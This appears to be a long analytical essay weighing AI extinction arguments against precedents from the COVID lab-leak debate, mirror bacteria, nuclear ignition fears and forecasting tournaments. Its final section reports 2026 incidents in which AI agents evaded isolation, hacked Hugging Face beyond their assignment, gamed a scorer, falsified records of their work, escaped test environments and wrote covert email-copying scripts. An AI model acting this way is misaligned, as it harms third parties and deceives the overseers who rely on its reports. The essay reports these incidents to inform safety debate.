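COVID-19 first appeared in Wuhan, China, which has one of the world's main centres for research on bat coronaviruses. On 19 February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the disease did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who organised the statement, ran a group that had passed American research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and the statement did not mention this. In March, five virologists argued in *Nature Medicine* that the virus was not a laboratory construct and said they found no laboratory scenario plausible.

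The virologists' evidence supported the first of these conclusions much better than the second. They had studied the virus's genetic sequence, which may contain signs of deliberate alteration. But if a researcher catches a natural virus from a bat sample, its sequence will still look natural. An article that Al Jazeera published in Arabic in August 2026 makes the same point, that a leak doesn't imply design.

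Some officials kept the possibility open in private. Analysts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency were considering a laboratory origin by March 2020, according to *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, from U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning group that has sued for many of these records. Three months later, scientists in the agency judged it plausible that an engineered virus had escaped. In public, the idea stayed disreputable for about a year. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that said people had made the virus, and a joint team from the WHO and China called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". That May, eighteen scientists wrote to *Science* asking for a proper investigation of both natural and laboratory origins, and Facebook dropped its ban.

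The scientists who called a lab leak a conspiracy theory in February 2020 reasoned badly, wherever the virus came from. A leak required no conspiracy and no new science, and nobody had yet investigated the possibility. Unlike Hume's Indian prince, who had never seen ice, these scientists had precedents. Sixteen years earlier, researchers had caught a closely related virus in Asian laboratories four times. Some of the scientists were also responding to the cruder claim that China had built a weapon, and they treated the two claims as one.

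### What official bodies have found since

Part of the evidence for an animal origin is that many of the first known patients had links to the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. Studies in *Science* also suggested that the virus had jumped from animals to people at least twice. The WHO's experts accept that the market helped the virus to spread but could not confirm that the first infection happened there. The case for a laboratory origin rests mainly on the institute's location, its collection of bat viruses and complaints about its safety. According to Al Jazeera, the American intelligence report declassified in 2023 found no direct evidence that the institute had held the virus or a close ancestor before the pandemic, or that any particular accident had started the outbreak.

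A near-identical virus would do much to settle where the pandemic virus came from, as the 1950 strains nearly did for the 1977 flu. Nobody has produced one from an animal or a laboratory freezer. The closest known relatives are bat viruses that share 96.1% and 96.8% of the pandemic virus's genetic code, according to ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence* (2026). That code is about 30,000 letters long, so even the closer relative differs in roughly 950 places, far too many for a direct ancestor.

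In June 2025, after more than three years of work, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that "the weight of available evidence" suggests the COVID-19 virus spilled over from an animal, either directly from bats or through another species. WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale, and information about the work and safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories, but had not received what it needed. According to TerraDaily, the group's chair, Marietjie Venter, said that laboratory theories "could not be investigated or excluded". TerraDaily also reported that one member had resigned that week and three others had asked for their names to be removed from the report. In the 2026 *Nature* article *COVID's origins*, 23 of the original 27 members repeated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal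 origin and that there can be no certainty without more data.

Investigators without access to the laboratories would find little evidence of a leak to publish, even if one had happened. The balance of peer-reviewed papers is therefore weaker evidence on whether the virus leaked than on whether it came from the market. The same lack of access means that nobody has good positive evidence for a leak.

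American intelligence agencies are split on the origin of COVID-19. In January 2025 the CIA concluded, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). The change was not based on new intelligence. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a memorandum of 17 January 2025 from the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' analysis. According to the memorandum, the CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in favouring a laboratory origin, while four other agencies and the council itself still favoured a natural one. All considered both explanations plausible. Two agencies, whose names are redacted, had changed their confidence levels because of new reporting. Hart, in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter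 that favours the laboratory explanation, gives the FBI's confidence as moderate and the Department of Energy's as low.

| Who | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Research-related incident | Moderate |
| CIA (January 2025) | Research-related incident | Low |
| US Department of Energy | Research-related incident | Low |
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural contact with an animal | Low in the public summary of 2021 |
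| WHO advisory group (June 2025) | Animal spillover | No certainty without more data |

American intelligence agencies use "confidence" to describe the quality of their evidence, not the probability of their conclusion. An agency can judge a lab leak more likely than not, but with low confidence because its information is thin or hard to check. Agencies on both sides can therefore report low confidence and still think they are probably right, though a single good document could change their minds.

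The American government released the memorandum to U.S. Right to Know in June 2026. In a covering letter dated 16 June, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) listed the agencies that had withheld parts of it. Two days later the Director, Tulsi Gabbard, published other records under the heading *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which presents the virus's "lab-leak origins" as fact and gives no confidence level. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) takes the same position. Anthony Fauci, who ran the American institute that funded the research, says that both explanations are plausible and that the evidence leans towards nature. Çebi Demir (2026), in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*, noted that the agencies had still reached no definitive conclusion and that nobody had independently verified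 the new documents. The publication of Fauci's pandemic diaries revived the dispute in July, as Carlson (2026) reported in *Animal spillover?*, but neither the diaries nor the material from Gabbard and the White House identified the missing virus.

The agencies disagree much less about whether anyone had altered the virus. In the 2023 report, nearly all of them judged that it was probably not genetically engineered, and all rejected the idea that it was a weapon.

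### The bet

COVID-19 easily met the threshold in Rees's bet, with more than a million reported deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. Whether he won depends on the virus's origin. When UnHerd wrote about the bet in 2021, its deadline had passed and nobody had settled it. That June, Rees (2021) returned to it in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* in the *New Statesman*, which asked whether it was time to decide a winner. In The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, Matt Ridley, a science writer and a friend of both men, predicted that Rees would probably have to pay, but thought this would be the wrong result. Rees feared that identifying a villain would worsen relations between America and China.

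Neither man can prove that he won from the official findings of 2025 and 2026. If investigators later traced the virus to a laboratory, Rees would win even if it were a natural bat virus, because his wording covers any error. A leak of a natural virus would vindicate his fear of accidents, but there would still be no confirmed engineered pandemic. Rees might also have won an earlier version of the bet because of the 1977 influenza, if the laboratory explanation is right and hospital patients count as casualties.

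### How much the comparison can support

Someone who uses engineered pandemics to make the parity reply must show that sensible people dismissed the danger as absurd and that it came true. The second fact is missing, even for a person who thinks COVID-19 probably leaked from a lab, because a leaked virus need not have been engineered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a leak is 50% and that one leak in five would involve an altered virus. The chance that COVID-19 was engineered would then be 10%, and the agencies' judgement suggests it is lower.

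It is doubtful that people dismissed engineered pandemics as absurd. Governments banned biological weapons by treaty in the 1970s, and the United States stopped funding some experiments in 2014 because it thought a laboratory might start a pandemic. Leitenberg, Ouagrham-Gormley and Thorstad doubted the danger, but they gave reasons concerning expertise, motives and the many things that would have to go right for an attacker, and nothing since 2020 has refuted them. In early 2020, people did dismiss the idea that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory. That episode is a fair warning against treating an unwelcome idea as disreputable, but the idea was an explanation of a pandemic that had already begun rather than a prediction of one, and it may be false.

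Engineered pandemics are more useful as an example of a risk that governments act on before it has happened. No virus altered to be more dangerous is known to have caused an outbreak, yet few people would call the rules on such research hysterical. So a critic can't fairly reject the AI extinction claim merely because nothing like it has happened. The critic can still reply that the rules on viruses rest on things people have seen, including laboratory workers getting infected and ferrets infecting one another, and ask for similar evidence about AI. The example also doesn't show governments acting on a risk of extinction, since most of those rules would make sense even if the worst case were another COVID-19.

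### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed that they would be safe. No one could make them yet. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one form of each. Proteins are made of left-handed building blocks and DNA of right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. The scientists published a technical report of about 300 pages with the warning.

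Their argument starts from well-understood biology. Immune systems recognise and break down microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, much as a right-hand glove fits only a right hand. Many of those defences would probably fail against mirror-image molecules, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail too. A mirror bacterium that found enough to eat could therefore infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with little to stop it. The authors thought nobody could build one for at least a decade. Some of them had wanted to build one, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up.

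The conclusion that a mirror-image microbe might kill much of the living world sounds at least as strange as a rogue AI, but few biologists dismissed it as absurd. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the risk, and UNESCO's bioethics advisers recommended a precautionary moratorium the same year. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist who makes mirror-image molecules, objected in *Nature* that a whole mirror organism was a very distant prospect and that broad restrictions could obstruct useful work, such as developing drugs that the body breaks down slowly. He mostly disputed how far off the danger was and how much research to restrict.

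People on both sides of the AI dispute can use this case. A defender of the AI warnings can point out that respected scientists called for a halt to prevent a catastrophe nobody had seen, on the basis of an argument, much as biologists had done before Asilomar. A critic can reply that immunologists could check the argument step by step, and that experiments had already shown mirror-image proteins resisting the enzymes that digest ordinary ones. That puts parts of the process at level 3. Nobody has measured whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food inside a human body to multiply, and the warning may turn out to be a false alarm. The warning was also easy to heed, because the few people trying to build a mirror cell could stop without losing much, whereas AI companies would have to give up the product they sell.

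## Whether either comparison supports a claim about extinction

The people who doubted the atomic bomb were wrong about a weapon that can destroy a city, whereas the AI extinction claim is about the death of everyone. A critic can accept the nuclear half of the parity reply, and even suppose that COVID-19 came from an altered virus, and still object that neither case is a precedent for extinction. Nine countries own more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, but nothing has yet disproved a 1945 prediction that such weapons would never end the human species.

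Events haven't proved that person right either. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so nobody has seen what a large exchange would do. But the objection is sound, though limited, because physicists learned between 1933 and 1945 that a bomb would work, and nothing they learned implied that it would kill everybody.

### The fear of burning the whole Earth

Atomic physics once produced its own extinction claim. According to the historian Thomas Moynihan in *The fear of a nuclear fire that would consume Earth*, it began as showmanship. When Soddy and Rutherford talked in 1903 about a detonator that could blow up the planet, their science was barely a year old and they had no evidence that one could exist. Newspapers took up the idea within months. After the geologist John Joly linked the idea to new stars in 1909, other people wondered whether these were planets whose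 scientists had made a mistake. In 1924 an engineer at Sheffield University boasted that he was about to split atoms, and local journalists reported that he might evaporate the city and the universe. One frightened correspondent thought he would be less keen if he were married with children.

Edward Teller raised a more specific extinction risk in 1942. A fission bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei fused, which would heat the air next to them, and so on until the whole atmosphere had burned. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, who led much of the bomb research, as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

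The calculation that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up in August 1946, as Los Alamos report LA-602, compares two rates. Fusing nitrogen nuclei heat the air, but hot air also cools. Each nitrogen atom has seven electrons, and a hot electron gives off radiation whenever it swerves past a nucleus. Air is transparent to most of this radiation, so the energy escapes. Let

S = energy lost as radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion

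The fire can spread only if S is below 1. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the fusion rates, and the lowest S they calculated was still about 1.6, at around a hundred billion degrees. By their figures, heating enough air to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tons of uranium, while the New Mexico bomb had fissioned about a kilogram of metal. A larger fireball would also cool faster, because radiation that struck hot electrons on its way out would carry off more of their energy.

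A margin of 1.6 is small compared with the error at Castle Bravo, where the designers were wrong by a factor of 2.5. But the physicists found that margin after exaggerating the danger, and at a temperature no bomb could produce. The margin is at least 1.6 at every temperature, so engineers could not overturn this result by changing the temperature. *Don't Worry* discusses a 1940 reassurance about uranium that engineers did overturn by changing the conditions.

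The three conceded that some more complex kind of burning might sustain itself, and called further work "highly desirable". In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, ruled out a self-spreading fire in the Earth's air and oceans. They found that one would be possible only in seas with twenty times as much heavy hydrogen, lit by a bomb of 20 million megatons.

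Critics can fairly point out that the one extinction claim nuclear physicists examined closely, Teller's suggestion that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, was false. But he and his colleagues rejected it by comparing the energy the reaction would gain with the energy it would lose, a calculation that did not depend on how much was at stake. A physicist who dismissed the idea as absurd would have been right only by luck. The episode also shows that vivid fears can be a poor guide to danger. Moynihan observes that while people worried about the planet catching fire, nobody clearly foresaw fallout, which went on to kill people. That is true of the early speculators, though Frisch and Peierls warned in 1940 that the wind would spread radioactive material.

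### What forecasters expect

Most deaths in a large nuclear war would probably come from famine, because smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues simulated how six different amounts of smoke would affect the climate, crops and fisheries. They estimated that, if countries stopped trading food, more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Researchers at Los Alamos have disputed how much smoke would rise that high. Even in the study's worst case, well over a billion people would survive, and Australia and New Zealand could still feed their own populations.

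The most careful attempt to estimate the probability of extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants forecast alone and then in teams. Because no one could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, they could instead win prizes for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

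The medians for particular causes show how differently the forecasters treated the two outcomes:

| Cause, and who forecast it | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| Engineered pathogen, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 1 in 6 |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |

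Superforecasters thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, and only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Comparing their median forecasts gives only a rough idea of what any single person believed, but the gap is large. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun as saying that doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The superforecasters' figures support him if "doom" means a catastrophe, but not if it means extinction. Many published figures for "p(doom)", a person's guess at the chance of disaster from AI, are ambiguous in the same way, because some people mean extinction by it and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

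There are good reasons not to rely heavily on any of these numbers. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The figures for pathogens come from side surveys, and only seven specialists in biological risk completed the later one. The conference-goers of 2008 put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic at 2%, which is 200 times the superforecasters' figure. The most troubling result is that the median estimate of extinction risk among members of the public fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the institute's question used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Such changes presumably affect experts and superforecasters less, but nobody has measured how much less.

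Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion moved neither side much. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because their forecasts could not be proved wrong for decades. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the superforecasters had expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $63 million. Even so, when the organisers went back to a few participants in May 2023, most kept their forecasts.

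### RAND's attempt to find a way

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They did not estimate how likely extinction was. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. Vermeer says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started out sceptical.

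The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it fired every warhead at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would raise less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The team could neither call extinction from disease likely nor rule it out.

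The third method, which few people worry about, was to release industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic people make in a year, would make the whole Earth too hot to live on. In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team calls this "a true extinction threat" but admits that it is unclear what AI would contribute.

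The team concluded that an AI would need four things to carry out any of these plans: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer, who began as a sceptic, thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps without intending to. He argues against halting AI development, but on whether AI could kill everyone, he writes that it is "not absurd to say it could".

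The team's first requirement is open to question. People have driven many species extinct without aiming to, mostly by taking over their habitat. An AI system that took people's land and energy for another purpose might drive them extinct in the same way. The RAND scenarios don't cover this.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, argues instead that an AI could take control first and then cause extinction by any method, as slowly as it liked. Conquerors seldom kill everybody. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. This is a fair criticism, because RAND's team assumed that the AI would have to hide its plans from people, and an AI already in control would not need to. But the example also weakens the argument,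 because the Germans mostly wanted the Dutch alive and working. Taking control first would make it easier for an AI to kill everyone, but extinction would then depend on whether it had a reason to do so.

### Whether size counts against a claim

Defenders of the parity reply can say that their argument never required nuclear weapons to be an extinction threat. Yudkowsky and Soares drew a weaker lesson from Fermi, that an event's large consequences are no reason to think it won't happen. The ignition episode supports this lesson as well as the bomb does. Nitrogen in the atmosphere fails to burn because of how hot electrons behave, which doesn't depend on whether anyone lives on Earth.

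Taken strictly, though, the lesson is too strong. Very deadly disasters are rarer than moderately deadly ones, so the size of a predicted disaster is some evidence against the prediction. The Hiroshima bomb killed on the order of 100,000 people, and killing all eight billion would mean 80,000 times as many deaths. If disasters ten times as deadly were ten times as rare, a disaster that size would be 80,000 times as rare as one like Hiroshima. If they were only three times as rare, it would be about 220 times as rare. Both rates are invented for illustration, and a new technology may not follow the old pattern. Extinction is also harder to cause than a very large death toll because it requires killing everyone. As in RAND's example of a hypothetical pathogen, killing 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and they are likely to be the hardest to reach.

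A person may reasonably start with a lower probability for AI extinction than for an AI disaster that kills a million people. How much lower is debatable, and the comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't help settle it, because they have not caused human extinction. The comparison does show that a predicted disaster can't be dismissed just because of its size.

### Looking for survivors

The other reply is that nuclear war would spare people in bunkers and on remote islands, whereas an AI could search for them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that participants in the tournament may have given AI the highest risk of extinction because it "can deliberately hunt down survivors". The last column of the table fits his suggestion. Among superforecasters, extinction's share of the catastrophe risk was nearly ten times as large for AI as for nuclear war.

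Some participants were unconvinced. They pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and would be extremely hard to find, and that an AI would gain little from the effort. The best real comparison may be with efforts to wipe out a disease. Health workers traced the last natural case of smallpox in 1977, ten years after the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign. The campaign against polio began in 1988 and still hasn't finished. Smallpox shows that a determined agent can find every case on the planet, but polio shows that the last few can take decades. People, unlike viruses, could plan an escape, but the AI extinction claim also gives machines abilities that health workers lacked.

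If the reply is right, it answers the objection that nuclear weapons have never come close to killing everyone, but it does so by identifying a difference between AI and nuclear weapons. A defender who relies on it can't also cite nuclear weapons as a precedent for killing the last survivors. Whether an AI would pursue those survivors depends on what aims AI systems acquire and how well they can act on them, and the evidence for both has to come from AI systems.

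## What AI systems had demonstrated by late 2026

Nobody has seen the last step of the usual argument for AI extinction, a conflict in which everyone dies, but in 2026 researchers found quite a few signs of the other three steps in systems that companies already run.

### How capable the systems are

In 2023 the best AI systems could complete AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds. By September 2026 they could complete tasks that take experts hours or days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). Its co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

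The systems' abilities are uneven. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish. Chan and colleagues also note that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misreport what they have done.

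AI companies are handing work over to their models. By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its own software, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still set the direction of research and decide what to release.

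These are the company's own figures, and writing most of the code is different from causing most of the progress. Someone who doubts the first step can fairly say that no system is yet better than people at nearly everything, but AI systems now do some things an expert would find hard.

### A neutron count for AI research

Developers might reach far more capable systems quickly if each generation of AI did more of the work of building the next. Whether such a loop would sustain itself is much the same question that physicists asked about neutrons in early 1939. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tried to answer it with a formula. AI progress would keep speeding up, without any growth in staff or computing power, if

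(return to research) × (research gained per unit of AI capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that scale the last factor is about 6.5, so the middle factor has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher must make research at least 15% more productive.

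Cunningham and colleagues give a rough estimate of the actual gain. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which makes the product of the three factors about 0.6. The researchers conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

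The result depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. But Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9. If that is the same quantity, the highest value lowers the threshold from 15% to about 8%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. The product could therefore be between about 0.14 and 1.07. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

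Physicists in 1939 also disagreed about their count, but the number they were measuring was fixed, so more careful experiments could bring them closer to it. The middle factor in the AI formula changes with every new model. A chain reaction with a product of 0.6 would die out, but AI progress can continue at that value because companies keep adding chips and staff.

Some evidence suggests that AI progress has already sped up. Pistillo and colleagues cite a METR report that found Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, probably with help from the company's internal AI systems. Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold has not been reached but think newer systems are likely approaching it. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They calculate that progress would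 be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI systems did all the research, the return to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and there were no other bottlenecks.

Several obstacles could prevent a software-driven explosion in AI progress. Researchers may need ever larger experiments to test their ideas, and Chan and colleagues concede that such an explosion looks impossible if the computing power for experiments has to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Some tasks may also resist automation, although *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that these bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

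The time each turn takes also limits the loop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the time for each turn shrinks rapidly towards zero. A generation of neutrons takes about ten billionths of a second. A large training run can take three months, and at that pace 80 generations would take 20 years. Developers can improve a model without retraining it from the beginning, so the loop may turn faster, but nobody knows how much faster.

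Even a product well above 1 would support only the first step. A very capable system endangers people only if it has a harmful goal or serves someone who does.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents, models that act on their own with software tools, in a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

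Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they began looking for other ways to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined it anyway. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest.

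The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. They were trying to get past a check on their methods that, as METR understands it, OpenAI never put in place.

The agents gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could change its private source code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended at once. OpenAI noticed unusual activity a week later.

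OpenAI found in its investigation that agents had communicated in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these incidents as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

METR's account has its own limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the text notes every important removal.

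Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that between April and July 2026, Claude models got onto the internet from a badly configured test run by an outside company and accessed the systems of three real organisations. It also lists a Google model that broke into three companies in May by guessing passwords and using exposed credentials, and an Anthropic model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The Decoder reported that METR has documented 44 cases of agents defying their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results.

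On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* quotes the company's guess that the behaviour came from safety training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions.

### The sceptics' reading

Sceptics regard these incidents as badly run tests that did limited harm. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks, and had left a way out. LeCun argued roughly this when he said the agents were doing what people had asked. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" anthropomorphises the agents, which makes good headlines but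 hides the real issues.

The sceptics are right about motive. Nothing in METR's account suggests that any agent sought to hurt people. The agents wanted a passing score. But the argument for AI extinction requires only that an AI pursue an unintended goal, not that it be malicious, and the July attack is a clear example of an AI pursuing such a goal.

The bad configuration explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they went on to attack. The agents had themselves reasoned that the attack was outside their assignment, so it is also hard to say that they did what people asked. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

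The sceptics have a stronger point about selection, because newspapers report the break-ins and not the many runs in which nothing happened. Nobody can work out from 44 incidents how often agents misbehave without knowing how many ran. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 joined the message board, and those were usually the ones with impossible tasks. However, about 700 of those 1,200 (58%) joined the attack.

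People can also mistake ordinary technical failures for rogue AI. In November 2026, after failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and the bank JPMorgan Chase, the US Homeland Security Secretary told Fox News that a contact in technology thought superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators and the companies blamed a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

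Pistillo and colleagues, who are much more worried than LeCun, call the year's incidents "bounded" loss of control, meaning events that could do great damage but that people can still contain, perhaps with great effort and expense. That seems fair, as long as nobody assumes that later incidents will also be containable.

### Novices in a laboratory

The cult in Nielsen's scenario would need laboratory skill as well as a superintelligence's design for a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that skill AI could supply in 2025.

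Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet. The other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

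The trial had nine successes in all, too few to detect a modest benefit on that measure. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck. The models probably helped a little, but they almost certainly didn't give novices the skills of a virologist.

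The trial is good evidence for the sceptic about mid-2025 models used by beginners. It is weaker evidence about later models, which are much better, and it doesn't cover people who already have training. But it shows that a model can do well on written biology tests without being much help in the lab, and a defender who cites test scores as proof of danger has to account for that.

### Where each side would put AI on the scale

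On the five-level scale, level 2 means that someone has described a process, and level 3 means that researchers have observed its parts. A critic and a defender could agree on every fact above and still disagree about which levels the steps belong at.

| Step of the argument | Evidence by late 2026 | Critic | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems more capable than people at nearly everything | Better than experts at some research tasks, worse at others | 2 | 3 |
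| Goals nobody intended | Hundreds of agents trying to fool a scorer | 3, but only for faulty tests | 3 |
| Gathering resources and resisting being stopped | Unauthorised access, joint action, falsified records | 2 | 3 |
| A conflict that kills everyone | None | 2 | 2 |

On the third step, the critic has the better case about resisting shutdown. Hiding cheating from a scorer falls short of resisting being switched off, and agents that risked their own scores to help others weren't protecting themselves. The defender seems right about gathering resources. The agents obtained access and allies that nobody had given them because these were useful for their goal, as the argument predicts.

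Nothing on the list reaches level 4, where measurements show whether the whole sequence would work. The formula of Cunningham and colleagues comes closest, but it covers only part of the first step, and its uncertainty range spans the threshold. Measuring goals is harder still. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that developers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so passing these tests is weak evidence that a model will behave well.

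### Whether this is 1933 or 1939

In September 1933, Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction but knew of no element that could sustain one. The argument that AI could cause human extinction is further along than that, because companies have built capable systems and researchers have observed some of them pursuing unintended goals in the real world. By late 2026, dismissing the whole argument as speculation is about as out of date as citing Rutherford's proton calculations after the discovery of fission.

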